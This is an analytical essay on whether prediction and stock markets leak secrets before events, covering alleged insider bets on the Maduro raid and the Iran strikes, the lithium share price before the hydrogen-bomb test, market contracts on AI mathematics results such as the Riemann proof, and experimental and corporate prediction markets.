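American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors say that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant, had been helping to plan the raid since about 8 December. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and spent about $33,000 on roughly 13 bets. All of them were on Yes, in contracts on whether, by 31 January, American forces would be in Venezuela, the United States would invade, Maduro would be out of power, or President Trump would invoke war powers. The account placed its last bet on the evening of 2 January, according to Townhall, and made about $410,000.

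Nearly all of that came from one contract. In an announcement republished by Mondo Visione, the CFTC alleges that he bought more than 436,000 Yes shares in "Maduro Out by January 31, 2026?" between 30 December and 2 January and made more than $404,000. If he held the shares until they paid a dollar each, they cost him about $32,000, or 7 cents a share.

His average price was so low that at least half of his shares must have cost less than 15 cents each. He also can't have bought many at high prices, since at 50 cents his whole $32,000 would have bought only 64,000 shares, under 15 percent of his total. Someone who allegedly knew about the raid was buying heavily, yet during most of that buying the price still implied that Maduro's removal was unlikely.

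According to prosecutors, Van Dyke knew of the operation for 19 days before he placed a bet, so his trades could have given at most a week's notice. Mitts and Ofir found that the account placed its largest trades only hours before the announcement, so in practice the notice was shorter. The press and social media began to report unusual trading after the raid was public.

He may have waited because he was unsure of the date. The CFTC's complaint, as summarised in Mondaq's *CFTC brings first of its kind insider trading action*, alleges that he also bought shares in a "Maduro Out" contract that expired on 31 December, three days too early. InGame reports that his bet on an invasion also lost, because the operation did not meet the contract's definition of one. Even someone who allegedly helped to plan the operation could misjudge how Polymarket would classify it, and a researcher betting on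 whether a model "exceeds human experts" would run the same risk.

Van Dyke faces three charges under the commodities law, one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. He pleaded not guilty on 28 April (PBS NewsHour, *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel*, 2026). Jury selection took place in Manhattan on 7 December 2026 (Inquisitr, *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000*, 2026), the trial date given in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* (Cohen, 2026). The jury's view of whether the contracts were swaps could decide three of the five charges.

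His lawyers have not conceded that he placed the bets. They argue that a trader could have relied on public information, and they told the judge that prosecutors had failed to link the alleged crimes to New York, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). The price cannot show whether the bets were based on public information. Few other traders had drawn the same conclusion from the news when the price was 7 cents, but a skilled researcher also makes money by disagreeing with the market.

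The judge has barred the defence from arguing that the defendant is innocent because he kept his nondisclosure agreements. In those agreements he promised never to reveal classified information "by writing, words, conduct, or otherwise". If someone notices it in time, a large bet on a public blockchain might reveal something by conduct.

### Two strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Polymarket had a contract on whether the United States would strike by that day. According to Mitts and Ofir, six newly created wallets bought Yes shares at prices as low as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million. One of them, Magamyman, placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17 percent chance of a strike, and made about $553,000. If it paid 17 cents for every share, it staked about $113,000, or more if its own buying pushed the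 price up.

A price of 17 percent was already high for a contract with about a day left. If the chance of an attack stayed at 17 percent a day, the chance of one within ten days would be 84 percent. Traders evidently thought an attack was close, whether because of public tension or earlier leaks. Magamyman's trades could have added at most 71 minutes of warning, since the price had to move before anyone could react to it.

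Accounts of the February trades focus on the winnings, but an earlier American attack, on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, left a better record of how prices responded. The bombs fell between 18:40 and 19:05 Washington time on Saturday 21 June. Polymarket had separate contracts on whether the United States would act by each day from that Thursday to the following Monday.

In its April 2026 study, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked for longshot bets, which it defines as purchases of at least $2,500 by one wallet within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. The Thursday and Friday contracts had one such bet on Yes, which lost. The other three had 19, worth $164,292, mostly in the last hours before the attack. Eight wallets made a total of $1.8 million.

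Prices on those three contracts jumped at the same time, several hours before the attack and by far more than they usually moved in an hour. This is the clearest case so far of a secret showing up in a price before the event. Anyone watching could have seen that someone was rushing to buy, but not whether the buyer had inside information. Israel had been bombing Iran, so many people were already speculating about an American attack. The exact time was much harder to guess because the operation used decoy bombers and stealth aircraft that flew in from far away.

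The first suspicious bets came before the jump and were small. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*, an investigation with the newspaper Der Standard, describes an account called Skoobidoobnj that first bet about $1,000, some ten hours before the attack. It paid roughly 10 cents a share, bet a total of nearly $9,000 and won more than $100,000. Another account, 0xoracle, bet almost $4,000, the last of it an hour before the attack, and won more than $20,000. Ten hours would be enough time to disperse equipment or evacuate a building, but a stranger's $1,000 bet would persuade few people to do either.

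### How often longshot bets win

These accounts are known because they won, so they don't show how common such success is. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted all 66,425 longshot bets in markets that Polymarket had settled by mid-March 2026. Longshots won 51.8 percent of the time in military and defence markets, compared with 23.5 percent in election markets and 14 percent across the whole site. Each bet had an average price of 35 cents a share or less, so if prices were fair, no more than about 35 percent should have won.

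The researchers selected the bets by size and price alone, so the result avoids the circularity in Mitts and Ofir's screen. The excess of at least 17 percentage points is also far larger than the gap of less than one point that Mitts and Ofir found.

However, the bets were not independent. A single attack decided all 19 of the late bets in June 2025. Suppose that market prices correctly imply a 20 percent chance of an attack in each of ten international crises, and that attacks follow in two of them. If those two crises attracted 40 longshot bets on an attack each and the other eight attracted ten each, half of all the bets would win. With so few events, chance could produce that imbalance. The Collective accepts that market prices can also be wrong, as they were in 2024, when they were too low for Donald Trump and many longshot bets on him won.

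Some late winners may also have bet on news that was already public. In the twelve hours before military markets closed, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods. But the Collective treats a market as closing when Polymarket settled the contract, which can be well after the event. For example, an hour after the June attack, the account 0xoracle bet more than $14,000 that the Fordow nuclear facility had been destroyed. When doubts about the damage lowered the price, it spent another $4,000 at between 25 and 33 cents a share, and it won when confirmation came later that week.

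Even with these weaknesses, the win rate makes it plausible that some military bettors had inside knowledge. It does not reveal how many did.

Polymarket's contracts also give military insiders an unusually strong incentive to trade, because many contracts specify an exact day. The Collective compared 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, using prices from the first half of each contract's life.

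| Period the contract covers | Average price of Yes | Profit on a winning $1,000 bet |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 cents | $9,000 |
| More than a day, up to a week | 25 cents | $3,000 |
| More than a week | 43 cents | $1,325 |

An insider who knows the date earns almost seven times as much from a one-day contract as from one covering more than a week. The Collective recommends limiting how narrow a contract's dates can be, to discourage leaks. The public would also learn less about timing from broader contracts, and timing is most of what these markets have revealed.

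### Choosing wallets by their success

In August the Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to identify the likely insiders among the 12,355 wallets that had placed longshot bets. Its *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) labelled 556 of them "Orcas", meaning they bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75 percent of their longshot bets. The 152 Orcas active in military markets had together won more than $8 million.

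Winning is part of this definition. A newcomer who places a single longshot bet on an airstrike qualifies only if the bet wins, because that gives them a perfect record in one type of market. If 760 people with no inside knowledge each made one such bet at a fair price of 20 cents, about 152 of them would win and get the label.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective presents the Orcas' average return of 132 percent as a further sign that they are insiders. Most of that return follows from how the Collective chose them. A wallet that places equal bets at 35 cents, wins exactly 75 percent of them and holds its shares until the markets resolve makes 114 percent, and more if it buys at lower prices.

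Other features of the group do not depend on winning. More than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account. This timing is consistent with joining to use one secret, but also with joining to gamble because war was in the news. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would also have to count the new accounts that lost.

The April study gives a rough baseline for how often wallets build near-perfect records by luck. In markets decided by an institution, such as an army or a central bank, 18 percent of the wallets had won at least 90 percent of their longshot bets, compared with 11 percent in markets decided by the general public, such as elections, where the Collective expects little inside knowledge. On that baseline, about three-fifths of the near-perfect records in institutional markets would have appeared without any insiders.

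Linking wallets can provide stronger evidence, since one person who opens a new account for every bet otherwise looks like several lucky bettors. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, the analytics firm Bubblemaps linked nine accounts that had made more than $2.4 million, almost entirely from bets on American military operations. A Pentagon official told CBS that there were "dozens" of cases like Van Dyke's. Israel has also charged a civilian and a reservist with using classified wartime information to place bets.

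### Traders who follow the suspects

Around the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026, high-volume traders and automated wallets bought the same positions shortly after Orcas did, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. If they were copying the Orcas, they amplified the suspects' bets, as followers of the tracking services do. David Szakonyi, the group's co-founder, said that if the market can respond to these bets in real time, "so can military and intelligence agencies around the world".

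The order of the trades is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Longshot bets can be made only at 35 cents or less, so wallets chosen for winning them will nearly always have bought before most of the price rise. Traders who bought later may have been reacting to the rising price or to the same news. High-volume wallets lost 2 percent on average and bots lost 1 percent. Those averages include their other bets, but they suggest that following likely insiders, if these traders did so, was not reliably profitable.

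### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

The military bets gave between an hour and a week of possible warning, while a much older case gave months. In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know which metal the new American hydrogen bomb used as fuel, but a colleague who knew refused to tell him. Alchian listed the candidates, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He used a government yearbook to find the companies that produced them, then asked a broker for their share prices. The shares of one, the Lithium Corporation of America, had risen sharply. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and two days later RAND told him to withdraw it.

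The memorandum is lost, but Newhard (2014) repeated the exercise in *The stock market speaks*, using prices from old newspapers. The test, Castle Bravo, took place in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954.

| Date | Price of Lithium Corporation shares |
|---|---|
| 2 January 1953 | $5.25 |
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 |
| 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the test | $8.875 |
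| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 |

The shares rose 73 percent in the two months before the test and 461 percent over all of 1954. Three companies that produced other candidate metals gained between 61 and 64 percent that year. Comparing several companies made the inference possible, because general enthusiasm for atomic weapons would have lifted all their shares.

These prices do not match Alchian's memory. He recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and said he wrote the memorandum in January. The shares reached $13 three weeks after the test. In early January 1954, he would have seen only a recovery from September's low to roughly the price of a year earlier. Either he wrote the memorandum later than he remembered, or his evidence was weaker than he remembered.

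Lithium's use in hydrogen bombs was also less secret than the story suggests. Popular Science speculated about it in 1952, and on 28 January 1954, more than a month before the test, the Wall Street Journal called lithium "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb". Demand from makers of grease and ceramics was growing too, and the company's profit for the first nine months of 1953 rose to $113,071 from $16,446 a year earlier.

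Newhard argues that this commercial news was too gradual to explain such a large rise and that inside information may have contributed. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested this more rigorously by estimating how the share normally moved and checking whether its actual returns were unusual. The results supported Alchian's conclusion, although they depended somewhat on which period represented normal trading. The share price probably reflected the bomb programme, but it is much less certain that the price revealed anything before a careful newspaper reader could have known it.

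### Purchases and decisions

The lithium price could move months before a bomb test because a new bomb fuel requires mines, refineries and supply contracts long before then. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to start producing lithium for possible use in bombs in June 1951, almost three years before Castle Bravo. Miners, equipment suppliers and the company's managers could each see part of the growing demand without knowing what the government wanted the metal for. The price could aggregate their separate observations even if no one who knew the bomb's design traded.

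Investors can also profit by buying shares early. One who bought Lithium Corporation in January 1954 but guessed the wrong month for the test would still have made money as the company grew. A bettor who buys a deadline contract loses the whole stake if the event comes a day late, so they have good reason to wait until the date is firm.

An airstrike uses aircraft, bombs and crews that a military already has. Commanders can disguise the final preparations, and a president can postpone or cancel the attack at the last moment, so even the planners may not know whether it will happen until the final order. Outsiders have little information to combine, so the market price can't reflect the plan until someone who knows about it trades or tells others.

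Some of an AI company's secrets involve unusual purchases, and others don't. A lab that plans a much larger training run must first secure chips, buildings and electricity, and its orders may affect suppliers' share prices months before the run begins. A better training method that works on the lab's existing computers requires no unusual purchases, and neither does an alarming test result.

Even when investors can see a purchase, they may learn little about what it will make possible. The designers of Castle Bravo, the largest nuclear explosion the United States has ever set off, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, the isotope that made up 60 percent of the bomb's lithium. Nobody knew this before the test, so no share price could have reflected it. Afterwards, the people who had measured the blast knew its size, but newspapers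 were still reporting that the first hydrogen test of the series lay ahead. On 3 March, two days after the test, Lithium Corporation's shares cost $8.75, slightly less than before it.

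## Two mathematical advances and the forecasts made before them

Two results in mathematics allow a more direct test than the military bets, because each time staff at an AI lab knew about the achievement several days before the lab announced it. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

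The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. It implies that the number of primes below a large number x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than the square root of x. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky said that people had named this result in advance, more often than any other, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI. Anyone who accepts that argument would have wanted to know about the proof early.

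### Who knew about the proof

Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October 2026 with a mathematical announcement by OpenAI and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of similar statements. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude, according to The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026).

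The discovery came late on Sunday 15 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about "my ability to announce", because the company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. The shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, and Alpöge announced the proof the next day.

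At least one employee therefore knew the full result for four to five days, and Amodei may have known for nearly as long. It is unclear how many of their colleagues knew. Someone who followed the project could have become hopeful weeks earlier, but they would have been betting on an unfinished result, as the trader in the Google case allegedly did when he bet early on Kendrick Lamar.

A person who had only heard a rumour of the proof would have found it hard to judge. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. One expert told Quanta Magazine (*Transformation*) that the outline in ordinary language "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the code and confirmed the proof on Saturday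 21 November, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

### Public clues and forecasts that lagged behind them

Outsiders had some reason to expect progress on the Riemann hypothesis. On 10 August Anthropic published a paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose positions the hypothesis concerns. The paper lists Claude (2026) as its author and Alpöge as one of the people who studied the result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called it AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. In September OpenAI announced that its technology had been key to solving another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By 19 October an OpenAI paper had also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a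 weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Metaculus forecast for a solution moved more than 20 years earlier in about a year but was still some nine years too late. In late 2025, 21 forecasters expected a solution in December 2059. By July 2026 the forecast was in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz, and just before the announcement it was about 2035.

Many of the individual forecasts were stale. Mowshowitz points out that forecasters often don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation in November was probably earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. With 21 forecasters, a simple median is the eleventh date in order. If ten of them changed their answers to 2027 after the October news, the median would move only to the earliest date given by the eleven who had not updated. The time-weighting that Metaculus uses reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

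A median of 2035 also leaves some chance of an earlier proof. If the chance were the same every day, a median nine years away would imply about a 0.8 percent chance in any 40-day period. When asked about a 40-day window, Claude put the chance of a proof at only 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated".

When Claude later reviewed its mistakes, it found that the largest was failing to treat the question itself as a clue. People rarely ask whether someone will solve a 167-year-old problem within 40 days unless something has prompted them. Those who bet No early in Manifold's extinction-statement market made the same mistake.

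### Contracts on the wrong event

No real-money contract on the Riemann hypothesis seems to have attracted notice before the proof. The closest was Kalshi's contract on when Clay would next award a Millennium Prize. Its rules, reproduced in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, require Clay to officially announce an award. A submitted solution does not count, and neither does a journal article that Clay has not verified. According to Octagon AI, which publishes automated summaries of markets, Clay waits two years after a solution appears in a refereed journal before awarding a prize.

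The table gives the contract's prices before the proof. The last column assumes the proof is published in January 2027, which would be very fast for an argument of this length, and applies the two-year wait from then.

| Award announced before | Early 2026 | Mid-2026 | Could the proof make it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 cents | 3 cents | No |
| 2028 | 16 cents | 13 cents | No |
| 2029 | 21 cents | 33 cents | No |
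| 2030 | 33 cents | 38 cents | Possibly |
| 2035 | 57 cents | 58 cents | Probably |

An Anthropic employee who knew on 16 November that the proof was complete had no good reason to buy Yes on the contracts with the three earliest deadlines, unless she expected other traders to overlook the wait. She could have bought contracts with later deadlines and sold them at a higher price after the announcement. But those contracts covered all the remaining Millennium problems, and the Navier–Stokes result had already given traders a reason to expect an award. Kalshi's rules for this market also barred anyone with material nonpublic information from trading in it.

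The contract counted only a positive proof of a problem as originally stated, so it would have paid nothing if Claude had disproved the Riemann hypothesis. A disproof would have been at least as impressive a demonstration of the model's ability.

Even a large purchase would have been hard to interpret because the price was so erratic. Octagon AI counted only 5,537 contracts traded by early 2026. On 2 February the price of an award before 2035 rose from 49 to 74 cents, and two days later it fell back to 58, although nobody had solved any of the problems. An outsider who took that jump for a leak would have raised the alarm nine months early. In mid-2026 traders also gave an award before 2028 an oddly high 13 percent chance, since a solution would have had to be in print by the end of 2025 unless Clay waived its two-year wait.

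Polymarket had offered a contract with a looser rule, which would also have paid if Clay had declared a problem solved. Struct counted 228 traders and $50,000 in volume. The contract expired at the end of 2025, eleven months too soon.

Manifold had markets on the Riemann hypothesis itself, but few people traded them. In June 2026, 85 traders gave AI a 42 percent chance of resolving the hypothesis before 2035, according to CoinRithm, a site that tracks prediction markets. If the chance were the same each year, that would imply about a 3 percent chance by the end of 2026. The busiest market, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, had 178 traders but covered only 2025. In *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, 16 traders put the chance of no proof at 75 percent, under a rule that required publication in a prestigious journal.

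Another market would have misled observers about Anthropic's secret. In Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, traders put the chance at 5 percent. An Anthropic insider who knew that Claude had just finished a proof and wanted to profit would have bought No, which would have lowered the price. Anyone watching would have concluded that a proof had become less likely.

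The first of the five conditions for an early warning was therefore not met. People could bet on a prize, a journal article or a particular company's success, but hardly anyone was betting on whether a valid proof would soon exist. A contract that paid when independent programs accepted a Lean proof could have settled within a day of the announcement. Even such a contract would have given at most four or five days' warning of the finished result, and less if the insider had waited to bet.

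People at Anthropic may still have traded. On several of these contracts, an insider's best estimate was close to the existing price, so she would have had no reason to move it. A small order can also leave no lasting trace, as happened with the bets on d4vd.

A better contract might still have attracted no insiders. If Hanson's automated market maker, with b = 1,000, had offered a contract on a proof by the end of 2026 at 3 cents, an insider who raised the price to 50 cents would have risked about $660 to gain about $2,800. An employee whose Anthropic shares were about to get a public price would have had far more than that to lose.

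### Anthropic's share price

Unlike the lithium producer, Anthropic had no publicly traded shares while its secret was developing. Investors bought the first ones on 19 November at an offer price of $83, without knowing about the proof. The shares traded publicly for little more than a day before he announced the result, so a leak had almost no time to affect the price.

The shares fell below the offer price in the following days, reaching a low of $76 on Tuesday 24 November before recovering to just above $79 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*). The low was about 8 percent below the offer price.

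This doesn't show that investors thought the proof was bad news or ignored it. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive was unsettling the market at the time, and some investors were worried about spending on data centres. One fund manager said the offer had probably been overpriced, like most new listings. Anthropic's shares also had too little trading history for the kind of test Struby ran on the lithium shares.

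A share price is also a poor measure of this kind of advance. The $1 million prize is trivial for a company that investors had just valued at $1.5 trillion, and a new capability can alarm a government without changing a company's expected profits much.

### P versus NP after the announcement

The clearest market reaction came in a contract on a different problem, P versus NP, which is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. A practical method for doing so could break much of the encryption that protects banking and the internet. By 23 November, people on social media were panicking about that possibility, according to Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026).

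Kalshi had a contract on when someone would settle P versus NP. Within about a week, the price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software, pointed out the rise in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He had placed no bets himself, partly because he didn't think he had a "superior whisper network" to the typical buyer's.

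Mowshowitz thought the rise was an overreaction but that the earlier price had been too low. Although he follows AI closely, he had not known the market existed until he saw McKenzie's post. With so little attention on it, the contract could easily have stayed at 5 percent even after the August and September results gave people reason to raise their estimates.

The price for a resolution before 2027 was stranger, at 16 percent with 37 days left. If the daily chance had stayed the same until the end of 2027, the price for a resolution before 2028 should have been about 85 percent, so traders were treating the next five weeks as unusually promising. That pattern could come from a rumour from inside a lab, but it could equally come from panic or from the tendency of cheap Kalshi contracts to be overpriced. Mowshowitz considered 16 percent too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low.

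The repricing came after the Riemann proof, so it gave no warning of the proof. It showed how traders used one surprising result to revise their expectations of another, which can be useful to someone who hasn't thought about the connection. It may also have given anyone with inside information on P versus NP an ideal time to buy, because a lab employee's orders that week would have looked like those of everyone else who had read the news.

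### The 2025 Olympiad gold medal

Contestants took the 2025 Olympiad on 15 and 16 July. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Neither lab could have known its result before the contest, so OpenAI insiders had at most about three days to trade on it, and Google DeepMind insiders had at most about five. Before that, they could have known only how well the models did on practice problems.

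Outsiders could take the possibility of an AI gold medal seriously without a leak. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* had 216 traders, and its price before the results was 52, 63 and about 70 percent at different times. The traders argued over public evidence. One pointed out that leading models had scored under 5 percent on that year's American olympiad. Another replied that Gemini 2.5 had since scored about 25 percent, but the first trader was suspicious of that score because the model had come out after the problems. Others noted that specialised systems avoided errors by writing formal proofs.

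Manifold's broad rules allowed a system to write its proofs in ordinary language or in Lean, if it met the human time limits and had no internet access. Reports in reliable publications were enough to settle the market. The July results fitted those rules well, so the price before the contest had been a reasonable guide to an achievement that surprised many mathematicians.

One Manifold user wrote that real-money markets were at 30 percent while Manifold was at 70. Another user suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI winning gold, so the two prices may not have been for the same event.

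The rules of Polymarket's contract support the suspicion that its traders were betting on something narrower. According to the first sentence, the contract would pay if "any AI gets a gold medal" in the Olympiad by the end of 2025. But the outcome was to be determined from the websites of two organisations, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, each with its own competition. The contract would pay if either organisation demonstrated that an AI had won its challenge or prize. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced gold-medal scores but had won neither competition.

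Struct counted 929 traders and about $1 million in volume on this contract. Yes shares last traded at 0.1 cents. That price accurately forecast what Polymarket would pay, but it was a very poor measure of what AI could do. Someone who saw only the headline question and the final price would have concluded that no AI had come close to a gold medal.

An OpenAI employee who learned the result on 17 July and bought 10,000 Yes shares at 30 cents would have lost her $3,000 if she had held them to the end. She could have profited only by selling them after the announcement to people who had read the headlines but not the rule. An employee who had read the rule, and knew that her company had not entered either competition, would have bought No, pushing down the price of Yes even though she knew that AI had succeeded.

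There is a reasonable argument for naming outside organisations. If a contract pays on a lab's own announcement, the lab's employees can influence the result they are betting on, and the public has to trust the lab's account of its own test. Manifold partly avoided this by requiring reliable publications to report the score, though journalists mostly rely on what a lab tells them. An independent grader who could assess any system would have been better than either arrangement. The two named organisations were independent, but neither was committed to judging every system that reached the standard.

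This contract was well traded, but its settlement rule missed the capability it was meant to track. The lead time was also very short. The final price can't show whether lab staff traded, because an insider who understood the rule and an outsider who doubted AI would both have bought No.

### The same rule in 2026

Polymarket listed the contract again for 2026 and named the same two websites. A few weeks before that year's Olympiad, Struct showed only 99 traders and about $6,000 in volume, with Yes at 82 cents. In the most recent week of trading, one user made all the purchases of No, totaling about $13. Those orders were enough to keep the displayed chance at 82 percent.

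Meanwhile, according to CoinRithm, 402 traders on Manifold put the chance that an AI would get a perfect score in 2026 at 80 percent. A perfect score is more than enough for gold, and two labs had already reached the gold standard a year earlier, so the chance of another gold must have been close to 100 percent. Polymarket's lower price therefore probably reflected doubts about the settlement rule. Even that price may have been too high, since the same rule had led to no payout after the successes of 2025. The market had only $1,596 of liquidity, so a trader who was sure of the answer could have earned little by correcting the price.

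## Accuracy when few people know or few people trade

Many contracts on AI have only a few hundred traders, and perhaps none of them works at the lab in question. Outsiders rarely learn what each trader on Polymarket knew, so it is hard to tell from its markets whether so few people can produce an accurate price. Economists can study this question better in experimental markets, where the experimenter gives traders their information, and in markets that companies run for their own staff, where employees can legally bet on what they learn at work.

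### Traders who know the answer

Plott and Sunder, in *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (1982), had people trade a security whose payout depended on a random draw. Some traders, the insiders, learned the result before trading opened, and the others did not know who the insiders were. Once the group had repeated the exercise, prices moved almost immediately to near the value the insiders knew.

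The insiders earned virtually the same profits as everyone else. When the price adjusts at once, insiders have little time to buy cheaply, so the conditions that let a market reveal inside information quickly can also make that information nearly worthless to them.

Banks, in *Price-Conveyed Information vs. Observed Insider Behavior*, questioned the design because the same people had been the insiders in every round, so the other traders might have worked out whose orders to follow. Manifold's users could do that with the extinction statement, but traders can't when each insider is new and uses a new account.

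### Traders who each know part of it

In later experiments, Plott and Sunder gave each trader only part of the answer. *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1983, published in a journal in 1988) describes 11 markets, each with 8 or 12 students. In every round the true state was X, Y or Z. If it was X, half of the traders privately learned that it was not Y, and the other half learned that it was not Z. Any two traders with different clues could have worked out the answer together, but they could communicate only by trading.

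*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) explains how a price could reveal the answer even if no trader knows it. Suppose a certificate pays 50 francs (the experiment's currency) in state X, 240 in Y and 490 in Z, all equally likely, and the true state is X. A trader who has been told "not Y" values the certificate at 270, the average of 50 and 490. One who has been told "not Z" values it at 145. Someone who had been told "not X" would pay up to 365. If nobody bids more than 270, the traders can infer that nobody was told "not X", so the state must be X and the certificate is worth 50.

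One group came very close to this ideal. In its last four rounds the average prices were 240, 50, 489 and 489 francs, and the true values were 240, 50, 490 and 490.

Traders mostly failed to pool their information when the same certificate paid different people different amounts. In one of these markets, the certificate paid some traders 300 francs and others 60 in state Z, and nobody knew what anyone else would receive. A high bid could come from a useful clue or just from a large personal payout. In another market, prices drifted upwards and were about the same whatever the state. An event contract avoids this problem because it pays every holder the same amount, but its buyers may still be hedging or gambling, and other traders can't easily tell.

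When Corgnet and colleagues repeated the five successful markets with 144 new students and four times as much data, the theory of full pooling no longer fitted prices better than rival theories in which traders learn nothing from the price. They calculated that a reader who initially saw a 50 percent chance that such markets pool information should have raised that to about 95 percent after the original study, then lowered it to 0.2 percent after the replication. This assumes that any real effect is as large as the first study suggested.

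Corgnet and colleagues then tried a design closer to a real prediction market, with a separate contract for each state and the same payouts for everyone. In all eight sessions, prices ended up closer to the fully pooled values than to the values the rival theories predicted, but the average error in the final rounds ranged from less than 1 franc to 108 francs across sessions. The winning contract paid 125, 375 or 525 francs.

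The students also needed practice. In the first round of that market, the contract that would pay 525 francs traded at an average of 230. When the same state came up in the twelfth round, the average was 510. Traders in a contract on an AI breakthrough may get only one round. They also don't know whether anyone in the market has inside information, whereas the students knew that every trader had been given a clue.

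### Small markets at Hewlett-Packard

Companies began to test the idea with real business questions in the 1990s. Chen and Plott ran 12 markets at Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999, nearly all on a product's monthly sales (*Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, 2002). They divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges and issued a contract on each. Trading lasted a week, at lunchtime and outside office hours, with between 7 and 26 participants, mostly from marketing and finance. Chen and Plott added about five people from the company's research laboratories, who knew little about sales, to give the others someone to trade with.

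Hewlett-Packard had official forecasts for eight of the events, and the market's forecast was closer to the actual result in six. In one case, actual sales were 220, the official forecast was 249 and the market's was 230. In all eight, market prices correctly indicated whether the result would be above or below the official forecast.

But the improvement was usually small. The official forecasts missed by an average of 22 percent and the market forecasts by 20 percent. When the official forecast was badly wrong, the market forecast was nearly always badly wrong too. For one product, the company forecast sales of 1,838 and the market forecast about 1,794, but actual sales were 1,152. The traders worked for the same company and probably relied on much of the same information, so pooling their views could not correct a mistake they shared.

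The official forecast was also a weak benchmark because Hewlett-Packard used it to set quotas and pay, which gave people reasons to choose a figure other than their best guess.

The three smallest markets had 12, 12 and 7 traders, and there was no official forecast to compare them with. Their forecasts for three different products were nearly identical, all a little above 15. Actual sales were 30, 10 and 17, so one forecast was about 10 percent too low and the other two missed by around half. Three results are too few to judge small markets by, but these give little sign that the traders knew how the products differed.

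Later tests at Intel used a system closer to a racetrack betting pool. According to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, the system's forecasts were more accurate than the official ones 59 percent of the time.

### Google, Ford and Koch

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) covers much larger trials. Google opened its market to all employees, Ford opened its market to those with relevant expertise, and the conglomerate Koch Industries chose its traders individually. (This draft names Koch, but the version published in 2015 does not.) The last column of the table compares the markets' mean squared error with that of the companies' experts. This measure squares each miss before averaging, so large misses count for more.

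| Company | Period | Traders | Markets | Trades | Squared error compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2005–2007 | 1,465 | 270 | 70,706 | 27 percent lower |
| Ford | 2010 | 902 | 149 | 9,258 | 26 percent lower |
| Koch | 2008–2013 | 57 | 1,345 | 12,655 | 8 to 9 percent lower |

Only Ford's experts made formal forecasts, which were of weekly car sales. The market was more accurate than they were, but with 78 forecasts to compare, the difference was not quite statistically significant. At Google and Koch, the markets were compared with experts who had only helped write the questions, by choosing ranges or thresholds that seemed equally likely to them. These experts may not have tried as hard as a professional forecaster would.

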